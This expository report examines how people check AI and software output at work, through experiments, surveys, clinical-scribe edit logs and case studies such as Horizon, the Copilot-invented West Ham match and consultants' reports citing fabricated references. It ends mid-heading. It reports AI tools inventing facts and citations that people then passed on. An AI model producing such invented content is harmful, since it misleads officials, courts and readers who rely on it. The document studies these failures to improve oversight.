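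The effort a check takes also depends on the type of error. A reader can compare two digits in seconds, and a retrieved passage makes it quicker to confirm a date or a place. To find a conceptual error, such as a figure that measures the wrong thing, the reader has to work out what the figure should represent and may have to ask the person who recorded it. Software that puts a source beside every number will therefore help more with slips than with conceptual errors.

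### From ten tables to a report every day

Short online tasks are good at comparing conditions. Beck and Irons assigned people to conditions at random, so the differences between their groups are unlikely to come from who was in them. Staff will probably also find swapped digits more easily than misapplied definitions, and accept more errors when given a persuasive explanation. The percentages from these tasks are much less likely to hold for staff.

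One reason is that these tasks make people check. Beck's participants had to answer "Is this correct?" for every figure. Irons and colleagues excluded articles for which participants had not opened the evidence often enough, and replaced participants who repeatedly failed to do so. Their results therefore describe people who looked at the evidence, while someone who signs a daily report may not look at all. If an employee opens the source for one line in ten, chosen at random, and catches 74% of the errors on those lines (d in the checking formula), the overall detection rate is about 7%.

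As in the radiology experiments, errors were far more common than in most offices. They made up 57% of Beck's main set, 30% of Irons's answers and 22% of Biro's drafts. Beck's participants spent about 48 seconds on each of the last seven tables, and the researchers acknowledge that the task may have been too short for fatigue to show.

On the other hand, employees have advantages that online participants lack. They may remember last month's figure, know which depot often makes scanning errors, or be able to ring the person who made the count. Their name is on the report, and a mistake could have worse consequences for them than losing a £0.75 bonus. These advantages could outweigh the boredom of checking hundreds of reports, or they could matter less as signing becomes routine. The experiments can't show which is more likely, and Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) note in *Why and How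 People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* that little research exists on how people check AI output outside the laboratory.

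## Surveys and observation of checking at work

Most evidence on checking outside the laboratory comes from surveys, which reach thousands of workers but depend on what those workers noticed and are willing to admit. A few hospitals have also logged the edits doctors make to AI-written drafts before signing them. The logs count every changed word but don't show why the doctor changed it.

### The Melbourne and KPMG survey

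*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest survey, which the University of Melbourne ran with funding from the accounting firm KPMG. It covered 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and mid-January 2025, of whom 32,352 had jobs. Those who used AI at work answered questions beginning "At your work, how often have you…".

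| Behaviour | Never | Rarely | Sometimes to very often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relied on AI output without evaluating the information | 34% | 24% | 42% |
| Made mistakes in your work due to AI | 44% | 25% | 31% |

The survey's best-known results are that 66% of respondents have relied on AI output without evaluating it and 56% have made mistakes because of AI. Both figures include everyone who didn't answer "never", so people who use AI often are likely to be included even if they rarely skip the check. Someone who uses AI a hundred times a year and skips the check 1% of the time has a 63% chance of skipping it at least once that year. The 42% who rely on AI output without evaluating it at least sometimes are better evidence of a habit.

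Respondents to the same survey also reported how often they verify AI output, evaluate it critically or consider the tool's limitations. On average, about half said they do such things most of the time or always, and for each practice, no more than 7% said they never do it. These answers are consistent with the 66%, because a person can check most output and still leave some unchecked.

The figure for mistakes is harder to interpret, since people can't report errors they never noticed. A department that rarely rereads its work could therefore report fewer mistakes than one that checks carefully. Gillespie and colleagues also warn that people may understate behaviour that reflects badly on them, even in an anonymous survey.

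In a 2026 paper on Australian workplaces, which appears to restate the earlier results, KPMG attributes employees' mistakes to "relying on AI output without sufficient verification". The survey doesn't show that skipped checks caused the mistakes, because its question was only about mistakes "due to AI", which could include errors that a person checked for and missed.

Some evidence suggests that busy people check less. Employees who felt more strain at work reported more complacent use of AI, with a correlation of 0.31. This accounts for about a tenth of the variation between people, and it could also arise because careless use creates extra work.

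CPA Practice Advisor's *AI Slop Survey* (2026) reports that 35% of over 1,000 American workers rarely or only occasionally review AI output before using it. The survey came from Resume Now, which sells an AI tool for writing résumés. In another commercial survey from 2026, by the software company GoTo, 43% of employees said they had used AI-generated content that they suspected was poor or wrong, according to IT Brief Australia. If that figure is roughly right, much unchecked output comes from people who already doubt it, and they would learn nothing new from a warning that AI makes mistakes. The two surveys asked different questions, so they can't show whether habits have changed.

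All these surveys question people who use AI, who are often not the people who act on the result. Lockey and Gillespie (2025) report in *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work* that 61% of employees had avoided revealing their use of AI. A director who receives a briefing from one of these employees may assume that its writer has read the sources.

### Confidence and critical thinking

People may remember a particular task better than their general habits. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) asked 319 people to describe three tasks each that they had done at work with generative AI, which left 936 usable examples. All were recruited through Prolific, a website that pays research participants, and used such tools at least weekly. For each task, participants said whether they had thought critically and rated, from 1 to 5, how confident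 they were that the AI could do the task, that they could do it without AI, and that they could evaluate the output.

Participants reported critical thinking in 555 of the examples (59%). They reported it less often when they had more confidence in the AI, and more often when they had more confidence in themselves or in their ability to evaluate the output. Akgun and Toker (2026) point out in *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* that general trust in AI made no significant difference. To predict which outputs will go unchecked, a manager should therefore ask staff about the particular task, because their general opinion of AI may not help.

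The link with self-confidence fits Bainbridge's worry about operators who have never run the process by hand. But the survey doesn't show that confidence in AI causes people to stop thinking. They may be confident because they have checked similar output many times and found nothing wrong, in which case checking less could be sensible. Lee and colleagues did not assess whether the output was correct, so we can't tell justified confidence from complacency.

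The 59% isn't a checking rate either, since participants could count setting a goal or improving a prompt as critical thinking. The researchers gave them examples of critical thinking beforehand, which helped them recognise it in their own work but may also have encouraged them to report it. In their written answers, 114 of the 319 described comparing output with outside sources, and 23 described checking the sources the AI cited. Others may have done the same without mentioning it. Participants who hadn't thought critically gave reasons including lack of time and the belief that it wasn't part of their job.

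### Social workers and Pentagon staff

Interviews with social workers give a better idea of what people mean when they say they check. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, studied AI transcription tools, which record a conversation and draft an official record of it. In CELCIS's webinar on children's care, *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, the institute's Oliver Bruff described 39 interviews, mostly with social workers in England and Scotland. *Scribe and prejudice?*, by the institute's Imogen Parker (2026), says the research covered 17 local authorities.

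Some social workers spent two minutes checking the AI draft for glaring errors before pasting it into the council's system. Others went through it line by line, which took so long that the tool saved them no time. One removed a passage describing symptoms of suicidal thoughts, which nobody had mentioned in the conversation. A survey asking whether they review AI output would presumably miss these differences, since they would all say yes.

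None of the interviewees said that AI errors were getting into their own records, but some had seen possible errors in their colleagues' records. People may overlook their own mistakes, but it could also be that careful social workers were more willing to be interviewed, or that several interviewees had noticed the same careless colleague. Bruff said that councils tend to evaluate the tools by how much time they save, so it is difficult to say how often errors remain.

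Dumfries and Galloway Council in Scotland has a stricter rule. Its head of social work, Stephen Morgan, said at the webinar that staff must edit every AI-drafted note and take responsibility for it. Line managers then check that the records are personal to the child or family and don't look as though AI wrote them. A manager who wasn't at the meeting can judge the style but will have trouble spotting a plausible remark that the child never made. Removing the signs of AI authorship may also make later readers less cautious.

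The available account of military staff work comes from one person's experience. In *Automating the Action Officer*, Canter (2026) draws on time spent as an action officer at the Pentagon, a job that typically involves receiving a task, analysing the problem, writing a paper or briefing for senior officials and following up on the decision. Canter wants to automate much of this work, but warns that automating too much would weaken officers' critical thinking and lose the chain of human accountability. The warning is plausible, but Canter bases it on professional judgment and doesn't measure how officers check drafts.

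### Editing logs

Software can record how much of an AI draft reviewers change. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) covers 7,545 notes for which 31 doctors at the University of California, Davis, used an AI scribe in July and August 2024. Editing data were available for 960 of the notes. Doctors changed a median of 9% of the words, and individual doctors' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. They left 14.9% of the notes unedited.

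A doctor may leave a note unedited because the draft was good or because they didn't read it. Lee and colleagues note that office workers, too, can think hard about an output and rightly decide to change nothing. A high editing rate is also ambiguous. *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* found that doctors edit to correct errors and restore missing details, but also to match their specialty's style and prepare notes for billing and legal scrutiny. At Dumfries and Galloway, where staff must edit every note, the share of notes edited would mostly measure compliance with the rule.

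The Davis doctors also rated 356 drafts for errors. They had no concerns about 68% of them, but found omissions in 18% and invented information in 11.5%. In 5.3%, they found an error that could cause serious harm if uncorrected. The ratings don't show whether doctors left faulty drafts unedited, because the researchers didn't match ratings to edits note by note. If 32% of drafts had a fault and doctors left 15% unedited, anywhere from none to all of the unedited notes could have been faulty.

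Matching the doctors' ratings to their edits wouldn't be enough to show that the drafts were good, because the same doctors did both. An inattentive doctor would find few errors and make few changes, so the ratings and edits would agree even if the drafts were poor. Taylor and colleagues suggest monitoring the share of unedited notes to detect changes in doctors' vigilance. A rise would be a good reason to investigate, but better software could also cause it.

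An edit log is more informative when it separates additions from deletions. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, 20 doctors produced 248 notes with a scribe, adding a median of 50 words per note and deleting a median of 0. Adding words can repair an omission, but an invented examination stays in the record until someone deletes or replaces it. In at least half of these notes, either the scribe's draft contained nothing invented or the doctor left the invention in. The Davis figure combines additions, deletions and substitutions, so it can't show this pattern.

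Some researchers have instead timed how long staff take to review AI drafts. *Evaluating Patient and Professional Satisfaction and Documentation Time Reduction* found that revising a draft took primary care staff an average of 15.2% of the consultation's length, or about a minute and a half for a ten-minute visit. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in dentistry and medicine, cites an average of 4.5 minutes per draft in simulations.

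Timing is most useful for identifying notes that were signed too quickly to have been read in full. The median draft in the emergency department was 168 words long, which takes about 42 seconds to read at 240 words a minute, so a doctor who signs such a note after five seconds hasn't read it all. A gap of five minutes is harder to interpret, because the doctor may have spent it checking every line or doing something else.

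### Separating good drafts from absent review

A low editing rate can mean that the drafts are good or that reviewers aren't checking them. Distinguishing the two requires knowing which drafts contained errors. A hospital could keep the draft and signed versions of a random sample of notes, and give both to an independent auditor with a recording of the consultation. The auditor would mark the errors in each version without knowing which was which. If reviewers correct the errors they find, their detection rate is the share of errors in the drafts that are gone from the signed versions. Errors that appear only in the signed versions were introduced by reviewers.

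In this invented example, two clinics have identical editing logs:

| | Clinic A | Clinic B |
|---|---|---|
| AI drafts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Drafts that doctors edited | 100 | 100 |
| Faulty drafts, according to the audit | 50 | 300 |
| Faulty drafts that doctors corrected | 45 | 45 |
| Share of faulty drafts corrected | 90% | 15% |
| Faulty notes after review | 5 | 255 |

Both clinics edited 10% of their drafts, but Clinic A has good drafts and effective review, while Clinic B has poor drafts and hardly any effective review. An audit can tell them apart without covering all 1,000 notes. If the remaining faults are all in unedited notes, an auditor who examines a random 100 unedited notes from each clinic will find about 28 with faults at Clinic B and probably none or one at Clinic A. Estimating Clinic A's detection rate would take a much larger sample, because only one draft in twenty there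 has a fault.

The auditor also has to find the errors that doctors miss. Suppose doctors correct 40 of 100 errors, and the auditor recognises those 40 but only 10 of the other 60. The detection rate will appear to be 80% (40 of 50) when it is 40%. The recording reduces this problem. Planted errors avoid it because whoever inserts them knows where they are. Some software for drafting police reports uses planted errors.

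*What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* reports that few studies have compared real AI drafts with the notes doctors signed. *For the record* cites a before-and-after comparison of notes produced by speech recognition, in which human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. This is encouraging, but speech recognition errors are mostly garbled words, which readers notice more easily than statements invented by an AI.

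A routine report needs a different log, because its readers seldom edit it. The bus company could record how often anyone opens the source of a figure or queries it with a depot, and send someone to count the stock on a random sample of shelves. If the count shows that 2% of the report's lines are wrong and none of its sixty readers has queried a line all year, the lack of queries can't be due to the report's accuracy.

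## Civilian cases: health data, branch accounts, police intelligence and consultants' reports

Few organisations publish audits of how well their staff check reports, so the public mostly hears about a missed error after it has done enough harm for someone to investigate. Four civilian cases are documented well enough to trace an error from the software that produced it to the people who caught it.

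### England's missing COVID-19 cases

In autumn 2020, Public Health England (PHE), then the agency that tracked infectious disease, collected positive test results from laboratories and loaded them into the dashboards that showed the country's daily case count. Contact tracers, who rang infected people to ask whom they had met, also depended on these results. According to *PHE statement on delayed reporting of COVID-19 cases* (2020), the daily figures for 25 September to 2 October left out 15,841 cases, most of them from the last few days of that period.

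According to the Guardian, quoted by FlowingData (2020), the problem began when a laboratory sent its results as a plain list, which can be any length. PHE opened the list in Microsoft Excel, which cut off any rows beyond its limit of 1,048,576, or 65,536 in older versions. New results were at the bottom of the list, so the most recent cases were lost first. UKAuthority reported that PHE had confirmed that some files exceeded a maximum size.

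BBC News found that adding the missing tests nearly doubled the North West's published count for the week to 1 October, from about 9,000 cases to about 17,400. The increase was 8,348 cases, or 92.6%, though a few of these were results that arrived later.

Patients still received their results, and PHE said that those who tested positive had been advised to isolate. But contact tracing for the missing cases started late, according to Digital Health's *Investigation launched after IT error misses thousands of Covid-19 cases* (2020). In *Does Contact Tracing Work?* (2020), the economists Thiemo Fetzer and Thomas Graeber compared areas with many missing cases to similar areas with few, and linked the delay to more than 125,000 extra infections and over 1,500 extra deaths. That is about eight infections for each missing case, which is possible because each infection can lead to others in the following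 weeks. The estimate depends on how well the researchers matched the areas, because the missing cases weren't spread randomly across the country.

PHE found the fault overnight on 2 October, about a week after the first cases went missing. It did not explain in its statement how it found the fault. Comparing the number of results each laboratory sent with the number PHE loaded would have exposed it on the first day. Patients could not have made that comparison, and those who wondered why no tracer had called had no reason to suspect a spreadsheet error.

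### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

Horizon is an accounting system built by Fujitsu, which the Post Office introduced in its branches from 1999. It recorded each transaction and calculated how much cash a branch should hold. If the branch held less, the Post Office demanded the difference from the subpostmaster, the self-employed person who ran the branch.

Some of these shortfalls existed only in the software. In 2015, staff at a branch in Dalmellington, Scotland, tried to record a delivery of £8,000 in cash, but the screen froze. They pressed the key again, and Horizon recorded the delivery four times, so the accounts showed £24,000 more than the branch had received. The mistake resembles the double scan at the Northgate depot, but the storekeeper there isn't expected to pay for the missing brake kits, as subpostmasters were for shortfalls.

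Post Office investigators, prosecutors and courts relied on Horizon's accounts. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting on evidence from Horizon, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). There were 90 convictions in the previous 11 years. The yearly average rose from about eight to more than fifty, which could have prompted someone to ask whether the accounts were wrong. But a new system might expose thefts that paper records had hidden, so the rise didn't contradict what the Post Office already believed.

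The subpostmasters were the first to notice the errors, because they could compare the screen with the cash in the safe and their own records. Journalists took up their complaints in 2009, and 555 claimants eventually sued the Post Office. In December 2019, the High Court judge Peter Fraser ruled that bugs had caused false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could alter a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge. He found that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust". The evidence included Fujitsu's records of known errors, which a subpostmaster on trial years earlier would not have seen. Parliament quashed the convictions in May 2024, nearly 25 years after the first.

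English law had made the shortfalls harder to dispute. A 1984 act required anyone relying on computer evidence to show that the computer had been working properly, but Parliament repealed this requirement in 2000 (Law Society of Ireland, *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules*). Since then, courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary (Ministry of Justice, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, 2025). Subpostmasters therefore needed evidence of a fault, and Fujitsu and the Post Office held most of that evidence.

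The presumption also makes it easy to confuse how often a system is right with how often the shortfalls it reports are real. Suppose 10,000 branches balance their accounts every week, and the software wrongly creates a large shortfall in one account out of every 10,000, or 52 a year. If theft by subpostmasters causes another eight a year, then 52 of the 60 shortfalls (87%) are false, even though 99.99% of the accounts are free of such errors. These numbers are invented, but they show why a court can't infer from a system's general reliability that a particular shortfall is real.

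The ministry has noted that making prosecutors prove that every device worked could slow down criminal cases. But Solicitors Journal argues that reform is urgent and that the presumption rests on mistaken conclusions by the Law Commission, which advises the government on changing the law. The ministry asked for evidence on the question in January 2025. In September 2026, the government's website still listed this as a closed call for evidence, so the presumption appears to remain in force.

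### A football match that never took place

In September 2025, West Midlands Police were planning for a match in Birmingham on 6 November between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv. An officer searched the national police football database for Maccabi's earlier visits to Britain and found nothing. Mark Roberts, the country's lead officer for football policing, explained in the Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) that Maccabi had played in Britain, but the database held no record of any incidents. The empty result was therefore mildly reassuring, but the force treated it as missing information that it needed to find.

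On 5 September, the force's intelligence manager used Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, to search for Maccabi's last match in Britain. Copilot returned a match against West Ham United on 9 November 2023 that never took place. A letter to MPs from the chief constable at the time, Guildford (2026), describes how the false result spread. The intelligence manager emailed it that day to the silver commander, who was responsible for planning the operation and included it in the plan. The manager also presented it at a meeting of senior commanders on 17 September. It then appeared in a report, dated 23 October, for Birmingham's Safety Advisory Group, which advises the city council on events at sports grounds.

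That report also described disorder around Maccabi's match in Amsterdam in November 2024. Sir Andy Cooke, then the chief inspector of police forces in England and Wales, compared its claims with Dutch official reports and interviewed the Dutch commanders. *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) lists eight inaccuracies, including the false match. The table gives four others.

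| Claim in the police report | What the Dutch evidence showed |
|---|---|
| 5,000 officers policed the disorder | Dutch commanders said they had deployed 1,200 |
| Maccabi fans threw members of the public into the river | One Maccabi supporter was thrown into a canal, apparently by a pro-Palestinian group |
| Maccabi fans seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | One report of an assault on one driver |
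| Several police officers were injured | One officer suffered hearing loss |

Some of the key claims about Amsterdam also came from Copilot, according to the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026). Others came from people. The chief constable called the figure of 5,000 a "professional assumption", while the Dutch commanders recalled giving the force that figure for the number of officers at a different match, in Paris.

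The false match didn't directly cause the ban on Maccabi's supporters. The advisory group decided on the ban on 16 October, and the police briefing that day didn't mention West Ham. But on 10 October a senior commander had sent the group's chair a letter with exaggerated claims about Amsterdam, some of them from an AI search. After public criticism, the group reconsidered the ban on 24 October, this time with the written report that included the false match, and the ban stayed in place.

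The police also had accurate reasons to worry, including intelligence that some local people planned to arm themselves against the visitors, so we can't tell what the group would have advised if the report had contained no false claims.

Several people had a chance to catch the errors. The committee found that the advisory group had not challenged the police enough, although the events in Amsterdam were on public record. The force also commissioned a review by other football policing specialists, carried out on 20 October. The force says in GB News' *West Midlands Police responds to new allegations* that the review "fully endorsed" its approach, but LBC quotes the review as calling a reduced number of away fans the "least worst" option. The false match was still in the report that the force wrote three days after the review.

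Outsiders exposed the errors. The Sunday Times put some of the report's claims to the Dutch police, who didn't recognise them, and published their response in November. On 1 December, Lord Mann, the government's adviser on antisemitism, told MPs that West Ham had played the Greek club Olympiacos on the date in question (The Jewish Chronicle, 2025). Anyone with a list of West Ham's results could have checked this. Mann added that if the match had been real, anyone preparing a proper intelligence report would have called London's police to ask how the fans had behaved. The chief constable replied that the item was wrong but irrelevant.

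By then the false match had stood for 87 days, and finding its source took another six weeks. On 6 January 2026, the chief constable told MPs that his force did not use AI and that the match had come from a Google search. According to his letter, he learned about Copilot three days later. The committee found that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that he had not intentionally misled MPs, but it criticised his lack of curiosity about the evidence. The force has since barred AI from similar intelligence work, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026). In September 2026, the police watchdog was still investigating him and three others for possible gross misconduct.

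### Invented references in consultants' reports

In July 2025, the Australian government published a 237-page report on its welfare system. It had paid the consulting firm Deloitte $290,000 for the report, which was written with some help from generative AI. The report cited academic papers that don't exist and a made-up quotation from a federal court judgment, according to Fortune (2025). Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report credited a colleague with a book she had never written, on a subject outside her field. Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed that it had used AI, and refunded part of the fee.

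A second Deloitte report, 526 pages long, advised the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador on health care, including how to keep doctors and nurses. The province released it in May 2025. In November, a local news outlet, The Independent, revealed that the report also cited invented papers, some under the names of real researchers. According to Catenaa, one paper could not be found in the database of the journal that had supposedly published it.

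Deloitte said that it had used AI to support only a small number of references and that correcting them didn't change its findings. Yet Fortune reports that the firm had used made-up papers to draw conclusions about cost-effectiveness. If the conclusions hold without those papers, the papers were never their real basis, and the citations would have misled a reader who tried to trace the reasoning, even if the advice was sound.

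The third report was marketing material. EY Canada published *Points of Attack*, a 44-page study of fraud in loyalty schemes, in late 2025 and withdrew it in May 2026. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI text and false references, had found that 16 of the 27 references were invented, according to Consulting.ca's *EY Canada takes down study after apparent AI hallucinations* (2026). GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* says that the company ran the references through its software and an employee verified the results by hand. Many of the links did not work.

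Readers could spot one error in the EY study without opening a link. According to the summary, all the world's loyalty points are worth $200 billion and 30% to 50% of them go unused, so the unused points would be worth $60 billion to $100 billion. Page 10 gave $200 billion as the value of the unused points alone. Ghani, an accounting manager writing in a professional magazine in 2026, argues that a routine analytical review, which tests whether the figures in a document make sense together, would have caught this.

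The study also spread errors that didn't start with EY. It cited a non-existent McKinsey report, and GPTZero traced that reference, word for word, to a blog post published six months earlier. An Australian newspaper then cited the EY study in an article that ran in more than 60 papers, and three AI assistants used it to answer questions.

### Who found the errors

Counting the consultants' reports separately gives six cases:

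| Case | How long the error stood | Who exposed it | What they compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 cases | 25 September to 2 October 2020 | The agency itself | Not stated |
| Horizon | 1999 to 2019 | Subpostmasters, then a court | Accounts with cash and error records |
| West Midlands Police | 5 September to 1 December 2025 | Journalists and a government adviser | Claims with Dutch police accounts and match results |
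| Deloitte, Australia | July to October 2025 at most | An academic | A reference with knowledge of a colleague's work |
| Deloitte, Canada | May to November 2025 | Journalists | References with published papers |
| EY Canada | Late 2025 to May 2026 | A software company | References with their links |

Outsiders or the people affected exposed five of the six cases. This doesn't show that they are generally better than internal reviewers at finding errors, because outsiders' discoveries are usually public from the start. If a reviewer at Deloitte deletes an invented paper before the client sees the report, newspapers have no error to write about.

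This difference alone could produce the pattern. Suppose staff find 100 serious errors and outsiders find ten, and that 2% of the errors found by staff become public, along with all of those found by outsiders. The public will then hear of twelve errors, and outsiders will have found ten of them, or five in six, even though staff found ten times as many overall. PHE could hardly have kept its own discovery quiet, because the correction added thousands of cases to a closely watched national total.

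GPTZero adds a further distortion because it scans reports that large consulting firms have made public, chooses which results to publish, and profits if readers worry about false references. Its findings about EY may still be correct, and anyone can check them by trying the links. But they don't show how common such errors are in consultants' work, because only clients see most of it and no count includes errors that nobody has found.

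The cases are more useful as evidence about particular checks. The false football match passed through a planning document, a meeting of senior commanders and a report that the force's leadership approved, and none of these steps included looking up the result. This single case shows that several layers of approval can lack a real check, but not how often this happens.

Except in the Horizon case, the outsiders had no special access. They had a reason to doubt a particular claim, or knew the subject well enough to find it odd, and then checked it quickly. The subpostmasters had the best evidence, the cash in their own safes, but the Post Office had the power to disregard it. The errors in their accounts stood for two decades, far longer than those in the other cases.

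### Automation bias and other causes

*When Computer Says No* (Clapton, 2024) presents Horizon as a case of automation bias. That fits the early years fairly well. Investigators had both the subpostmaster's account and the computer's, and they favoured the computer's, which is automation bias even in the strict sense.

Automation bias explains the Post Office's conduct less well after July 2013, when the barrister Simon Clarke advised it that a Fujitsu engineer who had testified for the prosecution had failed to disclose bugs he knew about. The Post Office went on defending Horizon until it lost in court six years later. By 2013 it had a reputation to protect, as well as convictions and money it had recovered from subpostmasters, so it was probably acting more to protect itself than out of trust in the system.

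How people respond to contrary evidence is a helpful but inconclusive clue. PHE corrected its figures within days, and EY withdrew its study. The chief constable of West Midlands Police conceded the false match as soon as MPs raised it, but in January he still stood by his officers' account of what the Dutch police had told them.

Cooke and the committee both attributed the force's errors to confirmation bias, the tendency to accept information that fits what one already believes. Mike O'Hara, an assistant chief constable, objected that the force searched for past matches while it still expected to host Maccabi's fans, so it can't have been looking for reasons to ban them. This is a good answer to the charge that someone went looking for the false match, but it doesn't explain why the error remained until late October, when the force was arguing for the ban and had less reason to question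 a claim about the fans' history.

Automation bias might explain why an intelligence manager first accepted Copilot's answer although the police database had nothing to support it. It can't explain why the most senior officers accepted the match, because nobody had told them it came from an AI. They trusted their colleagues, and the advisory group trusted the police, as such groups normally should.

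The COVID-19 error can be explained without psychology. The people who read the dashboard had no second figure to compare with the one it showed, and the agency's process evidently lacked a check that would have stopped the loss on the first day.

Ghani blames automation bias for the consultants' errors, on the assumption that someone reviewed the reports and trusted the AI. A reviewer who was short of time and never looked at the references, or who assumed a colleague had already checked them, would have let the same errors through. A warning about invented references might have helped any of these reviewers. The subpostmasters already knew that the accounts were wrong and needed Fujitsu's error records to prove it, so a warning about computer errors would have done little for them.

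## Military cases: missile warnings, target lists and intelligence reports

No one exposed the civilian errors for at least a week. Military commanders sometimes have to act on a report within minutes, and they can't undo an air strike if the report turns out to be wrong.

### False missile warnings in 1979 and 1980

The North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), run jointly by the United States and Canada, watches for missile attacks from a command post inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. In 1979, its computers processed data from satellites and radars and sent warnings to other command posts, including one at the Pentagon and one run by Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled America's nuclear bombers.

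On 9 November 1979, NORAD's computers falsely showed a mass attack. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the US General Accounting Office, explains that someone had accidentally fed a test scenario into the live system. Test scenarios are designed to look like attacks, so the display may have offered little sign of the error. But the test data had gone only into NORAD's computers, so the satellites and radars still showed no launches. NORAD then spent $16 million on a separate test site so that engineers no longer had to test software on the live warning system.

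The false warnings of June 1980 came from routine status messages. NORAD sent these messages to the other command posts around the clock to check that the lines were working. The messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random. NORAD's staff couldn't see the change because they had no display of what the system was sending.

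*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, describes a false alert on 3 June. At about 2:26 a.m., SAC's display showed two missiles launched from submarines towards the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC's staff called NORAD, which had no sign of any launch, but SAC's duty controller still ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. The display cleared, then showed missiles launched from land. A little later, the Pentagon's display showed missiles launched from submarines.

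Within minutes, all the command posts had concluded that the data were wrong, because the sensors showed no missiles, the numbers didn't follow the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. The command posts could check the sensors because the satellites and the main radar for submarine-launched missiles sent their data directly to each of them as well as to NORAD. SAC's staff could therefore compare NORAD's processed warning with the raw data it was supposed to come from. A camera on the Northgate shelf would let the bus company's director make the same kind of comparison.

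Some precautions continued after the staff knew the warnings were false. The Pentagon's duty officer called a conference of senior commanders, mainly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Under the rules for such a conference, the Pacific Command's airborne command post prepared to take off, and it took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that no missiles were coming. Three days later, NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault. The false warnings returned, and SAC's crews started their engines again.

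The staff had a lot of practice at judging doubtful signals, unlike someone who reads a stock summary that is nearly always right. From January 1979 to June 1980, the command posts held 3,703 routine conferences about sensor readings and changes to the sensors, or about seven a day. They held another 147 about detections of possible threats to North America.

GAO wrote that the false warnings "nearly caused an international crisis", while Hart and Goldwater denied that the country had come close to nuclear war. The senators have the better evidence on the risk of an American launch, since starting the engines was reversible and an attack would have needed many more decisions by senior leaders. But a crisis could have begun if the Soviet Union had noticed the bombers getting ready and misunderstood the reason. Hart and Goldwater worried instead that a real attack might follow a burst of false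 data while the staff were still looking for the fault.

NORAD replaced the line check with a message that contained no missile counts, and gave its staff a display of everything the system sent out. It also added programs to check that each outgoing message matched the data that went into it. SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data before alerting the crews. GAO testified in 1985 that false events were still occurring. It also found that NORAD's computers and those of other commands processed data differently, so two displays can disagree when neither has a fault, which makes comparing them less useful.

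### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign over Kosovo, an American B-2 bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav military supply agency, about 300 metres away. The CIA had proposed the target, and its director, George Tenet, explained the mistake to Congress in the *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999).

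The CIA had the target agency's street address but needed coordinates for the bombs. An intelligence officer consulted three maps, none of which showed the building. The officer then estimated its position with a land navigation technique that soldiers use to locate distant objects, but the estimate pointed to the wrong building. The technique gives only an approximate location, and Tenet said that nobody should use it for air strikes.

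Staff then checked the coordinates against several databases for nearby embassies, hospitals or schools. This check should have caught the mistake, but the Chinese embassy had moved in 1996 and every database that listed it still had the old address, about four miles away.

Checking more databases of the same kind would have made little difference, just as a second reviewer adds little when both reviewers rely on the same out-of-date table. Tenet said the databases existed to catalogue targets, so embassies got little attention, and that database updates were often the first work cut when staff were short.

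Reviewers at the military's European headquarters and in Washington also checked the target, but their database review only compared the coordinates on the target sheet with those an analyst had entered in the database from the same work. Tenet called this circular. The comparison could have caught a typing error, but not a correctly typed location for the wrong building.

The target sheet contained no warnings and no description of how the officer had found the building. The CIA had considered the proposal at three meetings without discussing the method. This is uncertainty absorption with unusually serious consequences, since a rough estimate became coordinates precise enough to guide a bomb.

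Elsewhere in the government, American officials had visited the new embassy, and a 1997 intelligence report gave its correct address. But the report was about something else, and nobody copied the address into a database. The people who knew the address had no reason to offer it, because nobody was asking about the embassy. According to the CIA's *China Embassy Bombing Memo* (1999), one group of analysts followed the online discussion of the target but didn't know enough to correct the mistake.

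One intelligence officer heard about the target by chance and doubted the proposed location, remembering that the supply agency's building was a block away. On 4 May, three days before the strike, the officer phoned the task force in Naples to raise the doubt, and that evening found information that supported it. But the officer didn't know that the building at the proposed location was already on the strike list, and left for a training course without passing the information on. The officer returned on 7 May, called again and learned that the aircraft was on its way. The people in Europe later said they had understood that the building might not be the headquarters but was still a legitimate target.

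The officer was right about the supply agency but did not know that the other building was an embassy. A clear procedure for disputed targets might still have stopped the strike, because doubt about the location was enough to justify a delay. No one told the senior managers who might have been able to intervene.

Afterwards, the US government set up a faster process for critical database updates, required its agencies to report when foreign embassies moved, and promised that in future conflicts it would ask other governments where their buildings were. In his annual report the next year, quoted in FAS's *May 2000 News* (2000), Tenet called the bombing "a painful wake-up call" about keeping databases current.

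### Patriot and Aegis

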